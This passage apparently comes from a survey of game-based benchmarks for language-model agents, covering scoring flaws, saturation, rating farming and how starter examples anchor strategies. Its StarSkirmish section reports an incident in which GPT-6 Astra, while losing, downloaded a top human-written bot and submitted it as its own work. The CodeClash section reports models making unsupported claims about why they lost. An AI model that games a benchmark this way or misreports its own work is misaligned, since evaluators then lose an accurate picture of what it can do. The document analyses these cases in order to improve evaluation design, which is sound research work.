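If everyone cooperates, all three players get the maximum reward, so nobody can gain by defecting. They would get the same reward if everyone defected, so mutual cooperation has no advantage. An agent that wrote gibberish would share first place with two cooperators, much as empty replies passed the impossible tasks in τ-bench.

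The fear of falling behind remains. In round five, which players knew was the last, switching from cooperation to defection against an opponent raises a player's own total, lowers that opponent's and leaves the third player's unchanged. The switch can never make a player lose first place and sometimes secures it, so defecting against both opponents is weakly dominant in that round.

Earlier in the game, cooperation can still help players form an alliance. Two players who cooperate with each other and defect against the third each earn at least 4 points per round, while the third earns at most 2, so the constant defector in the table loses by one point. The RLGaming team's trained agents drifted towards constant defection, and the team's small agent won only 1.9% of its games.

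If only a sole winner got +1, cooperating to the end would give everyone −1, so players would have a strong incentive to betray their allies. Allowing ties removes that incentive from the reward, but the rating system may have restored it. TrueSkill hardly changes the ratings of equally rated players after a draw but raises a sole winner's rating, so an agent trying to climb the leaderboard should prefer to win alone.

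In practice, agents almost never shared a win. The five agents in the Efficient division's final ranking filled 906 player slots, enough for 302 three-player games, and their win rates work out to 302 wins in total. If they played only one another, every game had exactly one winner. In2AI's agent had 191 of those wins.

Rewarding agents by their average points would restore the value of cooperation. An environment meant to measure alliances could keep the current rule, but its results should not be presented as a measure of willingness to cooperate. Either way, the environment should count invalid moves separately. The organisers saved the original text of every move, so someone could still count the invalid ones.

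### Rating farming and frozen opponents

During the open ladder, the organisers kept their own baseline agents online so that entrants wouldn't have to wait for a game. Some of these baselines were weak, and agents could inflate their ratings by beating them repeatedly.

Such wins normally earn little credit. But if an agent finds a trick that beats one baseline 99% of the time, the Elo formula will keep raising the agent's rating until it is about 800 points above the baseline's, even if the trick fails against every other opponent.

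For the final stage, the organisers matched entrants mainly with one another, fixed the baselines' ratings, and raised the minimum number of games from 15 to 50 in Secret Mafia and from 10 to 30 in each of the other games. They report that these changes reduced the incentive to farm. Fixing a baseline's rating would not be enough, since the agent in the example could still climb 800 points above it. Changing the matchmaking probably did more, although it left few possible opponents. The organisers suggest having more than 15 active agents in each track.

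They also released a frozen set of opponents, called MG-Ref, so that people can test new agents without a live competition. It contains three of the best agents from the Efficient division for Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma, and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule that balances seats, roles and opponents, and only the new agent's rating changes.

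This prevents anyone from playing only the weakest opponent and lets two research groups compare results directly. Choosing reliable agents also removes most of the errors, though one Codenames opponent, from STARS, gave illegal clues in a quarter of its final-stage games.

The main drawback is the small number of opponents, although the organisers explain how to add more. Developers can learn the habits of three or four opponents, as the exploiters did with KataGo's. All the frozen opponents use small models, so much stronger agents might win nearly every game and become hard to tell apart. The samples are also small, so the margin of error for a win rate is about 18 percentage points in Colonel Blotto and 10 in Secret Mafia. In Secret Mafia, one of the four opponents has to appear twice in every game to fill the six seats.

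### Why ten models tied at Colonel Blotto

Even with reliable opponents, a game can fail to separate agents. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five two-player games. Each pair played 300 single-round games, with no memory of earlier ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, every model scored between 48.5 and 50.6 at Colonel Blotto. In Cournot Duopoly, where two firms decide how much to produce and their total output sets the price, scores ranged from 7.8 to 48.9.

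The models tied at Colonel Blotto because they all divided their troops about evenly. Mammadli and colleagues call this an equilibrium and warn that a game can saturate as players approach one. The general argument is sound because in a two-player zero-sum game, players who all use equilibrium strategies get the same average result against one another.

But an even split is not an equilibrium once players have more than a few troops per field. In the MindGames version, which has 20 troops and three fields, a player who sends 7, 7 and 6 loses the first two fields, and so the game, to one who sends 8, 8 and 4. Any player who knew that the other models split evenly could have beaten them every time. The scores were equal because the models all split their troops evenly, and none of them could detect the pattern in single rounds without memory.

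In MindGames, Colonel Blotto players had nine rounds and saw the results as they went. The top three agents in the Efficient division, which almost never met an error, won 87%, 62% and 48% of their games. The similarity of their replies is not very informative, since every reply is just three letters and three numbers. The differences in win rate show that the game can still separate agents if they have time to learn about each other. It could saturate later, if most entrants learn to play unpredictably and well.

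To avoid saturation, Mammadli and colleagues recommend games in which both players can gain or lose together, because these often have several equilibria with different payoffs. However, different payoffs don't guarantee that a game tests skill. In Chicken, one of their games, each player dares or swerves, and both do worst if both dare. The two best scores, 87.5 and 87.3, came from models that always swerved, so a one-line program that did the same would have matched them. In their sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the winning model bid what the item was worth to it, which is the dominant strategy and one that a one-line program could also follow.

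### Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) presents a game for language models that is based on the television show *Survivor* and meant to resist saturation. Seven players start under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, the remaining players talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. A player therefore needs to survive the votes without making enemies of the players who will choose the winner.

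Murphy estimates one skill number for each model. A model's chance of winning is its number divided by the sum of all seven players' numbers. In 999 games with 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest skill, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. Seven equal players would each win about 14%, so the game clearly separated these models.

The argument is that contests between models resist saturation because they have no maximum score, unlike a fixed exam, so a new model can always beat the current leader. Colonel Blotto has no maximum score either, yet ten models tied. A contest can stop being informative if its players become equally good or all settle on the same behaviour. Murphy acknowledges the first possibility and says that leading models would then trade wins.

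Agent Island has an advantage over Colonel Blotto in that good play need not lead to a tie. The proof that equilibrium players get equal results covers only two players with opposed interests. With seven players, the result also depends on who allies with whom. But a collapse is harder to see in Agent Island because the rules break voting ties at random, so every game has a winner even if all seven players behave identically. A designer would have to look for win rates that all drift towards 14%, or one in seven.

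Alliances can also form for reasons unrelated to skill. When the two finalists came from different companies, a juror was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for the finalist from its own company. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and too small to distinguish from zero for Anthropic finalists. Suppose each of the five jurors would normally have a 50% chance of choosing either finalist. If two jurors share the first finalist's company and are 15.7 points more likely to vote for that finalist, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 62%.

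OpenAI made 11 of the 49 models, including the top three. The bias is too small to explain GPT-5.5's lead, but it makes the ranking depend partly on how many related models are in the field. Southampton's helpers in the prisoner's dilemma had a similar effect on purpose. Murphy notes that the scoring ignores such effects. Choosing jurors from companies with no finalist would remove this bias.

The one game log that Murphy prints contains a possible sign that players converge on the same speech. Both finalists argued that they deserved votes because they had applied consistent standards that anyone could check, and most of the other players made similar speeches. When one player pointed out that two rivals were using nearly the same phrases, three of the five remaining players voted to remove the one who had complained. A single game proves little, but the other logs are public, so researchers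 could check how often this speech wins. They could also enter a script that always gives the speech. All 49 players were language models, so the published results don't show how well such a script would do.

### Ten board games with balanced seats

Another way to limit the damage from a degenerate strategy is to average over many games. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ten modern board games, including Carcassonne, Azul and Ark Nova, in which players compete for resources and can usually win in several ways. If an otherwise average agent finds an exploit that always wins one of the ten games, its average score rises only from 50% to 55%. With three games, it would rise to 67%.

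The researchers tested 12 combinations of a language model and a "harness", the software that manages the model's tools and memory. They ran 48 three-player matches of each game, and every combination played 12 of them, four from each seat. The game engine gave agents a list of legal moves, which avoids most of the formatting problems in MindGames, but the arena therefore doesn't test whether an agent can work out which moves are legal. Players also can't talk to one another.

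The score is the share of opponents that an agent finishes ahead of, with half credit for ties. These are some of the results, including three programs that don't use a language model:

| player | Splendor | Azul | Wingspan | Brass | Ark Nova | average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol with OpenCode | 54% | 67% | 75% | 67% | 83% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen Code | 71% | 79% | 83% | 54% | 38% | 70% |
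| GPT-5.6-Terra with Codex | 38% | 33% | 46% | 79% | 75% | 50% |
| tree search | 67% | 75% | 0% | 83% | 8% | 45% |
| simple heuristic | 50% | 8% | 0% | 17% | 8% | 10% |
| random moves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

A ranking based on nine of the games put pairs of agents in the right order for the tenth game 84% of the time, so some general ability carries over from game to game. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5.6-Terra, which was among the best at Brass and among the worst at Azul.

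In Splendor, the simple heuristic program finished ahead of half its language-model opponents, so a high score there may not require much planning. Splendor's results were also the least repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues randomly split its matches in half, the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.69 for Ark Nova. Each simple program played only six matches per game, so these figures are rough, but they are good reason to test Splendor further before giving it a tenth of the total score.

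The harness can matter as much as the model. In a separate set of matches with the same starting positions and opponents, Qwen3.8-Max scored 33% at Splendor with one harness and 92% with another, doing better with the second in all six scenarios. After allowing for the four such comparisons in that study, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight, so it needs repeating. Until then, it is safer to attribute a score to the model and its harness together.

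## CodeClash and LLM Skirmish: language models that write competing programs

In the text games above, the language model chose every move itself. It can instead write a program that plays for it, then read the logs and revise the program for the next round. This lets the model test its program for mistakes before a game, and researchers can run old programs against new ones.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, ran 1,680 tournaments of this kind between eight language models. They presented the results at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each tournament took place in one of six games, or "arenas":

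- **BattleSnake:** snakes on a grid try to outlast each other.
- **Core War:** the contest between warriors described earlier.
- **Halite:** players compete for territory on a grid.
- **Poker:** the game is no-limit Texas hold'em.
- **RoboCode:** tanks move, scan and fire.
- **RobotRumble:** two teams of robots fight, and the team with more robots after 100 turns wins.

A tournament has 15 rounds. Both models start with the same simple working program, the game's documentation and a copy of the game for testing. In each round, a model can run up to 30 terminal commands to study the game and edit its program. The two programs then play each other, usually 1,000 times, and the one that wins more games wins the round. Both models get the logs, but not each other's code. A model keeps nothing from earlier rounds except what it wrote into its files.

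Playing so many games can turn a small edge into a near-certain win. A program that wins 51% of games wins about 73% of rounds, and one that wins 55% wins 99.9%. The ratings therefore measure how reliably one model's programs beat another's, but not by how much.

### Rankings in six arenas

Every pair of models played ten tournaments in each arena, which gave these Elo ratings:

| model | overall | Core War | Poker | Halite | BattleSnake | RobotRumble | RoboCode |
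|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 | 1408 | 1470 | 1423 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 | 1522 | 1339 | 1293 | 1409 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 | 1576 | 1357 | 1309 | 1338 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 | 1111 | 1253 | 1361 | 1033 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 | 1185 | 1369 | 1092 | 1217 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 | 1186 | 1115 | 1044 | 1315 |
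| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 | 824 | 833 | 1016 | 1033 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 | 784 | 860 | 1057 | 890 |

All six arenas separated the models clearly, unlike the single-round games of Colonel Blotto in which ten models tied. But the models' ranking changed a lot between arenas. For example, GPT-5 Mini was second in BattleSnake and last in Core War.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's first place depends on which arenas are included. It leads GPT-5 by 32 points in a simple average of the six arena ratings. Without Core War, GPT-5 would lead by 50 points, but if Poker were removed instead, GPT-5 would drop to third. When Yang and colleagues resampled their tournaments, pairs of models kept the same order 98% of the time. The resampling used the same six arenas, so it doesn't test how a different selection would affect the ranking.

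The overall results contain no clear cycles. In the pairwise win rates that Yang and colleagues report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 split their tournaments against each other evenly, and each won more than half of its tournaments against every other model. The only model to beat a higher-rated one was Qwen3 Coder, which won 52% of its tournaments against Grok Code Fast, a margin that chance could easily produce. But these figures combine all six arenas, so averaging could hide a cycle in one of them.

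Yang and colleagues also ran 20 Core War tournaments with six models each. The winner of a round differed from the previous round's winner 48% of the time, compared with 18% in two-player Core War. Some increase is expected with more players, because random winners would change 83% of the time with six players and 50% with two. Even allowing for this, the six-player tournaments were less predictable.

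### How varied the programs were

The BattleSnake programs that each model wrote in CodeClash generally became less alike over 15 rounds, whereas a collapse onto one strategy might have made them more alike. Yang and colleagues compared the ten programs that each model wrote against the same opponent, on a scale where 1 means identical text. In round one, the average similarity was 0.63 for o3 and 0.41 for GPT-5. By round 15, GPT-5's average had fallen to 0.16.

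Yang and colleagues describe this as substantial creativity. But the measure compares the programs' text, and programs with different text can play the same way, as Kumar and colleagues' Core War programs increasingly did. A better check for a shared strategy would be to play all ten BattleSnake programs against the same opponents and compare their results.

### Whether the models learned from their logs

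Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review records of the models' editing sessions to find out how the models decided what to change. On a sample of 100 sessions, GPT-5's answers matched the majority view of three human reviewers 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the question.

Every model except the two Claude Sonnets made edits unsupported by logs or tests in more than 65% of rounds. Models often read the first few lines of a log and then explained a defeat that happened much later in the game. In 17% of rounds overall and 46% in BattleSnake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about why it had lost. It tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 20%.

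o3 came third even though almost 80% of its rounds had unsupported edits. It changed only about 51 lines per round, an eighth as many as the Claude models. A model can evidently do well in CodeClash without learning much from its logs, perhaps because a good first program matters more. A form of restricted play could test this by preventing one model from seeing the logs, or from editing its program after round one.

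Yang and colleagues also report that models rarely recovered from a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of rounds after a loss. For o3, the figures were 65% and 26%. After five losses in a row, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a 10% chance of winning the next round.

This pattern can appear even when neither side changes its program, so it does not by itself show a failure to adapt. Suppose a model wins 90% of rounds in three-quarters of its tournaments and 14% in the rest, with both sides keeping the same programs throughout. It wins 71% of all rounds but only about 34% of those that follow a loss, because most of its losses come from the tournaments in which it is outmatched. The recovery figures show that leads tend to last, but the editing records are better evidence that the models learned poorly.

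### When the models could see each other's code

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the program their opponent had used in the previous round. The paper's main text gives the arena as Core War, but the appendix gives it as Halite. Halite seems more likely, because GPT-5 came out ahead of Claude with and without this access, as it did in the Halite ratings.

| model | rounds in which it looked at the opponent's code | rounds won | change from hidden code |
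|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The model that looked at its opponents' code the least gained the most. Each model played only 20 tournaments in this test, and rounds within a tournament tend to go the same way, so changes of this size could be due to chance. Still, the test provides no evidence that the models could use an opponent's source code to develop a counter-strategy. If they could, publishing the code would make the arena a good test of whether a model can find a best response.

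### Human programs and newer models

In the game RobotRumble, Yang and colleagues matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 against *gigachad*, the top open-source program on the public leaderboard. Claude could revise its program after every round, while *gigachad* stayed fixed. Claude lost all 150 rounds and won none of the 37,500 games.

The paper's headline claim that top models lose every round against expert human programmers is based on this single pairing. The result does show that much better play was possible in RobotRumble, so the models' ratings there compare fairly weak players.

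A later version of the paper adds a ladder of human programs for each game, 264 for Core War and 58 for RobotRumble. A model starts with the weakest program's code and plays seven rounds against each opponent. It moves up if it wins at least three, including the last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached number 205 in Core War and number 43 in RobotRumble. The paper treats higher numbers as better, but that would put Claude behind GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both games, and Claude easily beat those two models in the main contest. The results make more sense if number 1 is the strongest program, which would mean Claude got past roughly the bottom quarter of the human programs.

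These results cover models from 2025. The CodeClash leaderboard still listed only the same eight models in March 2026, although CodeClash has since added arenas for supply-chain negotiation, cyber defence and a Bomberman-style game.

Other contests suggest that the gap with people has narrowed. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model easily beat the human finalists in a division that the programmer Przemysław Dębiak had narrowly won against an OpenAI model the year before. Entrants in that division don't have to outplay an opponent's program, so the result may not carry over to CodeClash. One anecdote points the other way. In *Show HN*, a forum thread about a one-on-one coding game, a reader asked why Gemini 3.1 had lost to a bot called Clowder. The person who replied suggested poor spatial reasoning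 but wasn't sure. Running *gigachad* against current models would be an easy way to update the comparison.

### LLM Skirmish

LLM Skirmish (2026) uses the same cycle of writing, fighting and revising in a real-time strategy game. Each player starts with one fighter, three workers and a building that produces units, and wins by destroying the opponent's building. If both buildings survive for 2,000 frames, a score decides the match.

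In LLM Skirmish, five models played five tournaments of five rounds each. In every round, each model wrote one script and played each of the others once. Each model played 100 matches across all the tournaments. Models received the rules and two example strategies, and from round two they could also read the results of their previous matches. If a script failed an automatic check, its model had up to three attempts to fix it, whereas a broken program in CodeClash loses the round to a working one.

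| model | wins in 100 matches | Elo rating | change in script quality, round 1 to round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 1778 | +20 points |
| GPT 5.2 | 68 | 1625 | +7 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 | 1427 | +6 points |
| GLM 4.7 | 32 | 1372 | +16 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26 | 1297 | large fall after round 1 |

The last column comes from a simulation of 7,750 matches in which all 125 scripts played one another. A script's quality is its win rate in that simulation. Every script faces nearly the same opponents, so a rise in this rate means that a model's scripts got better. An ordinary win rate can also rise because the opponents got worse. Researchers could run the same kind of simulation with the programs from CodeClash.

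The smaller gains are uncertain despite the thousands of matches, because each model wrote only five scripts per round and their quality varied widely. Win rates for Grok's scripts ranged from 6.5% to 75%. If a model's scripts typically differ from their average by 20 points, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 13 points. Gains of 6 or 7 points could easily be due to chance, and even Claude's 20-point gain isn't conclusive. Reducing this uncertainty would require more tournaments with new scripts, not more matches between the same ones.

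### Gemini's early rush

Gemini 3 Pro's scripts had the highest win rate in round one, about 70%, and the lowest in rounds two to five, averaging 15%. Its first scripts were about a quarter as long as those of Claude and GPT 5.2. Its most common strategy was an early rush, like ZZZKBot's in StarCraft.

Claude Opus 4.5 focused on its economy in round one, which left it open to a rush. LLM Skirmish identifies GPT 5.2 as the model that took advantage of this.

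Gemini's early scripts probably kept winning against later scripts, which suggests that the rush didn't stop working because the other models learned to defend against it. LLM Skirmish gives Gemini's round-one win rate as 70% in one place and 71% in another. Gemini played only 20 real matches in that round, which can't produce a win rate of 71%, so the figure probably comes from the simulation. If so, Gemini's early scripts also faced every model's later scripts. Even if they beat all of Gemini's own later scripts, they must have won about 65% of their matches against the other four models' scripts, most of which came from rounds two to five.

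On that reading, the rush still worked and Gemini's later scripts were worse. If Gemini had submitted its first script five times, it might have won around 65 matches, close to GPT 5.2's total, instead of 26, as long as no opponent prepared specifically for it.

LLM Skirmish suggests that Gemini overloaded its context, the text a model can consider at one time. Gemini read more of the earlier results than any other model before writing its next script. LLM Skirmish also says that the software connecting the models to their files may have suited Gemini badly. Giving Gemini a short summary of its matches, or using different software, would help separate these explanations.

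Whether the rush was degenerate depends on what the game is supposed to measure. LLM Skirmish is meant to test whether models learn from earlier rounds, and a script from round one has none to learn from. If that script can win about two-thirds of its matches throughout the tournament, it is a degenerate strategy in this field of opponents, even though it exploits no flaw in the simulator and is a legitimate way to win a strategy game.

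A designer could check this by splitting the simulation's results by round. If Gemini's first scripts beat most scripts from round one but few from round five, the repeated rounds produced counters to them. If Gemini's first scripts did equally well against both, the field needs opponents that can defend, as it did with ZZZKBot. The MicroRTS LLM Competition, another strategy contest from 2026, includes three rush bots among its six reference opponents. These three bots test whether an agent can survive a rush, but they may not expose an agent that has no other strategy.

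### Problems outside the game

LLM Skirmish's author spent much effort stopping one model from reading its opponents' strategies in advance. Softmax's *Grid Wars*, in which four AI players write programs for a game based on Core War, collects all four programs at the same time and seals them before the fight, but this only helps if the models can't reach the files some other way.

LLM Skirmish also has a public ladder where people and their agents can submit scripts. At first, submitting a new version reset the script's score, so someone with a high score did best by never improving the script, even though the project exists to test improvement. The author later removed this incentive by changing the matchmaking.

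A reset penalizes even a real improvement. Under the Elo formula, a version that is 50 points stronger than the old one wins about 57% of its matches against it. If the old version is rated 1700 and the new one restarts at 1500, its owner loses 200 points and has to gain 250 to end up 50 ahead. The new version might also be worse. A ladder could avoid this by testing the new version separately and keeping the old one in place until the new one overtakes it.

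### Rewarding improvement

Unlike a single match, repeated rounds give opponents time to find a counter, but they also give a model time to damage its own work. In CodeClash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never used 18 of them after the round in which it made them. In LLM Skirmish, GPT 5.2's best script came from round two and won 89% of its simulated matches, while a round-five script with 39 helper functions ranked in the bottom tenth.

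The scoring in both contests also favours a good start. A CodeClash model that loses the first eight rounds and wins the last seven loses the tournament, although it may have learned more than its opponent. Counting only the last five rounds would more directly reward learning, but a model that wrote a strong program at the start and never changed it could still win.

A simple control would be to enter each model's first program, unchanged, in every later round. Comparing its results with those of the revised programs would show the effect of the revisions. Fixed opponents also help. In *I made a 'benchmark' where LLMs write code controlling units*, Miseri has each model first spend ten rounds improving its program against one human-written bot.

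## How reference examples shape what agents do

Starter programs and fixed opponents make a contest easier to enter and its scores easier to compare, but they can also influence which strategies agents choose. A reference example is a sample strategy, starter program, demonstration or baseline opponent supplied with an environment. Anchoring is the influence of such an example on an agent's behavior, beyond that of the rules and payoffs.

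| reference example | what the agent gets | how it can influence the agent |
|---|---|---|
| sample strategy | a finished strategy to read | the agent may copy the plan or parts of it |
| starter code | a working program to edit | keeping a feature takes no effort, while replacing it does |
| training demonstrations | recorded games to imitate | further training starts from the recorded way of playing |
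| baseline opponent | a rival to play against | the agent may learn only what beats that rival |

An agent that resembles an example wasn't necessarily influenced by it, because it might have found the same strategy on its own. Entrants can also ignore an example, as they did with the sample program in Axelrod's first tournament. Many second-round entrants, however, followed the first round's successful programs.

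### Starter code and demonstrations

The organisers of the annual StarCraft AI Competition offer newcomers UAlbertaBot, a complete bot that they can modify. Steamhammer, a descendant of UAlbertaBot, is also a full-featured starter bot and can play all three races. Its author warns that a complex starter bot constrains programmers more than a minimal one does.

If many entrants start from the same bot, their near-copies can also distort the ranking in favour of agents that exploit that bot's weaknesses. In 2018, many barely altered copies of a bot called Locutus entered StarCraft tournaments. The licence for its author's next bot, *Stardust*, therefore bars modified versions from competitions without written consent.

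Entries can grow more varied from a shared starter program, as the text of CodeClash's BattleSnake programs did. They can also grow more alike from different starting programs, as Kumar and colleagues' Core War warriors did. But neither experiment compared starting from a supplied program with starting from a blank file.

The evidence about training demonstrations is better. AlphaStar was far weaker without human games, but the result in Go was different. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared a program that learned only by self-play with one of the same network design that learned to imitate expert games. The imitator predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day. Demonstrations seem most useful when random play almost never reaches a good strategy, as in StarCraft.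 The Go experiment didn't test self-play that started from human games, so it doesn't show whether demonstrations would have held the program back.

### The two examples in LLM Skirmish

LLM Skirmish gave every model two example strategies. Its documentation doesn't explain what the strategies do or report a tournament without them, so their effect is unknown.

The submitted scripts give only a hint. LLM Skirmish lists a favourite strategy for each model:

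| model | favourite strategy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ranged units retreat while shooting |
| GPT 5.2 | units with extra speed fight in swamps |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | fast, fragile units hit hard |
| GLM 4.7 | all units fire at the most dangerous enemy |
| Gemini 3 Pro | a swarm of cheap fighters attacks early |

The two examples didn't lead all five models to the same plan. They may still have influenced individual models, or supplied parts that all the scripts shared, such as the code for gathering resources. The descriptions also cover different aspects of play, so scripts with different labels could have a lot in common.

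Gemini's successful first scripts are the most worth checking. If one of the examples was also a rush, Gemini may have submitted a lightly edited copy, and its early win rate would mostly measure how good the example was. LLM Skirmish could test this by adding both unedited examples to its simulation of matches between all 125 scripts, which would take only 251 more matches.

### Training with defectors in MindGames

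In the MindGames contest, the RLGaming team used rule-based defectors to train its agents for the three-player prisoner's dilemma, and the agents drifted towards constant defection. They might have imitated the defectors, but defecting is also the best response to an opponent that always defects. We therefore can't tell from this result whether imitation or incentive caused the drift.

Other training partners could. The table shows what an agent would learn in a two-player version, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and total points as the reward:

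| training partner | an imitator would | a point-maximiser would |
|---|---|---|
| always defects | defect | defect |
| always cooperates | cooperate | defect |
| defects first, then copies the agent's last move | defect first | cooperate first |

The last partner is especially useful because it sets a bad example but rewards cooperation. Over five rounds, an agent that always defects gets 5 points. One that cooperates four times and then defects gets 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14. If an agent still opened with defection after long training with this partner, incentives would be a poor explanation.

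The contest's scoring, which favoured defection in the last round, is another possible cause. RLGaming's small agent rarely won, so its strategy didn't work well against the other finalists. But the strategy may have worked during training, so the losses don't show that the agent had imitated anyone. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the training with the same reward and different partners. They should also record how an agent's play changes if it trains against MG-Ref, the frozen reference opponents from *MINDGAMES*.

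### GPT-6 Astra and Stardust

An agent may also use an example unchanged instead of adapting it. This happened in October 2026 on StarSkirmish, a site where language models write bots for the original StarCraft.

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) describes the site's benchmark rules as they stood a week earlier. Each model had one hour to write a C++ bot that played the Protoss race on three maps. It could compile its code, play practice games and read summaries of them. It could also read the code of three demonstration bots. The scoring set the weakest demonstration bot at 0 and Stardust, the strongest human-written bot, at 100.

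On 2 October, GPT-6 Astra's bot was playing against Claude Opus 5.5's bot and Pluto, a human-written bot. Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that after struggling for much of the day, Astra downloaded Stardust and replaced its own bot with it. Kicevski (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* that the task was to build a bot, not import one.

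An exact copy of Stardust would be expected to score about 100 points on the benchmark without any of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so the download is an exploit. Kai McPheeters, who runs the site, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

Reports of what happened next seem to conflict. According to Kotzer, McPheeters said a few hours later that Astra could now beat top-tier bots. But Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes posts from two days after the incident, in which McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000 and answered no. The quoted posts don't name the opponent, so Astra may have beaten some strong bots and lost every game to a stronger one.

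A later benchmark, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), gives clearer results. Astra came first among nine models but won only 7% of its games (about 19 out of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain.

In this version, the models had no internet access, so they could not download public code, but they could still reproduce it from their training data. An organiser could check for this by comparing each submission with the known bots. The comparison should leave out the two standard code libraries that version 0.2 supplies, one for analysing maps and one for simulating combat. Stardust uses both, so a submission could innocently share that code with it.

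Version 0.2 also gives every model a skeleton bot that only gathers minerals. The change can't show how starter code affects strategy, because McPheeters also changed the models' software, reasoning settings, opponents and scoring.

### Practice opponents

StarSkirmish's practice games also influence agents. McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how often it practised against the seven strongest bots. The three highest-scoring models started doing this early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 even though it practised almost entirely against weaker bots.

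Nine models are too few to separate the effect of practice from the effect of general ability, since a better model might both choose harder opponents and write better code. Assigning practice opponents at random would separate the two effects.

All 13 bots that determined the score were also available for practice, so a model could do well by finding weaknesses in those particular bots. Results against familiar opponents were misleading in Li and colleagues' comparison. StarSkirmish could therefore keep a few human-written bots out of practice and report results against them separately.

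A small set of baselines can also influence a model that never sees their code. The MicroRTS LLM Competition leaderboard lists the reference opponents by name, and half of them are rush bots, so it is sensible to prepare mainly for rushes.

### Design fixation in people

Psychologists have studied how examples influence human designers under the name "design fixation". In *Design Fixation*, Jansson and Smith (1991) asked engineering students to sketch as many designs as they could for an object, such as a bicycle rack for a car or a measuring cup for blind people. One group also saw an example with known flaws.

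People who saw an example design produced about as many designs as those who didn't, but they used more of the example's features, including the flawed ones. In a task to design a spill-proof coffee cup, the instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had both. Students who saw the example were more likely to include them. Professional engineers showed a similar effect on another problem.

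Purcell and Gero (1996), in *Design and Other Types of Fixation*, found this effect in mechanical engineering students but not clearly in industrial design students, whose training puts more weight on producing something different. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, had 60 people sketch ideas for a chatbot's appearance after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example than those without one and produced fewer and less varied ideas.

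These studies measured features and variety, not success in a contest, so staying close to a good example could still help someone win.

### Copying by language models

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues gave 12 language models sample questions with answers before a new question. Replacing the correct answers with random ones typically lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The examples helped mainly by showing what the questions looked like, which answers were possible and how to format a reply.

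If that carries over to game scripts, a weak example could prevent nearly as many formatting errors as a good one. But models can also copy an example's content. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) found that when they placed misleading code before programming problems, the output of Codex, an early code-writing model, shifted towards that code.

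The order of the examples can also matter. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often or late in its examples. Reordering the examples could move its accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time.

All these models are several generations old, and most of the tasks had one correct answer. Current models may copy less from a misleading example, so a contest designer should measure the effect again.

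Language models can give similar answers even without an example. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. If several models submit the same strategy after reading an example, they might have done so without it. Determining whether the example had an effect requires a comparison with models that didn't see it.

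### What an example can gain and cost

A strategy can't win if its program doesn't run. Examples show an agent which commands exist and how to use them, so they should reduce the number of failed entries. Suppose that adding one example has these effects:

| | entries that work | win rate of working entries | overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no example | 60% | 55% | 33% |
| one example | 95% | 45% | 43% |

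The example raises the overall win rate by 10 points, although the working entries win less often. If the contest is supposed to measure strategy, the higher score is misleading.

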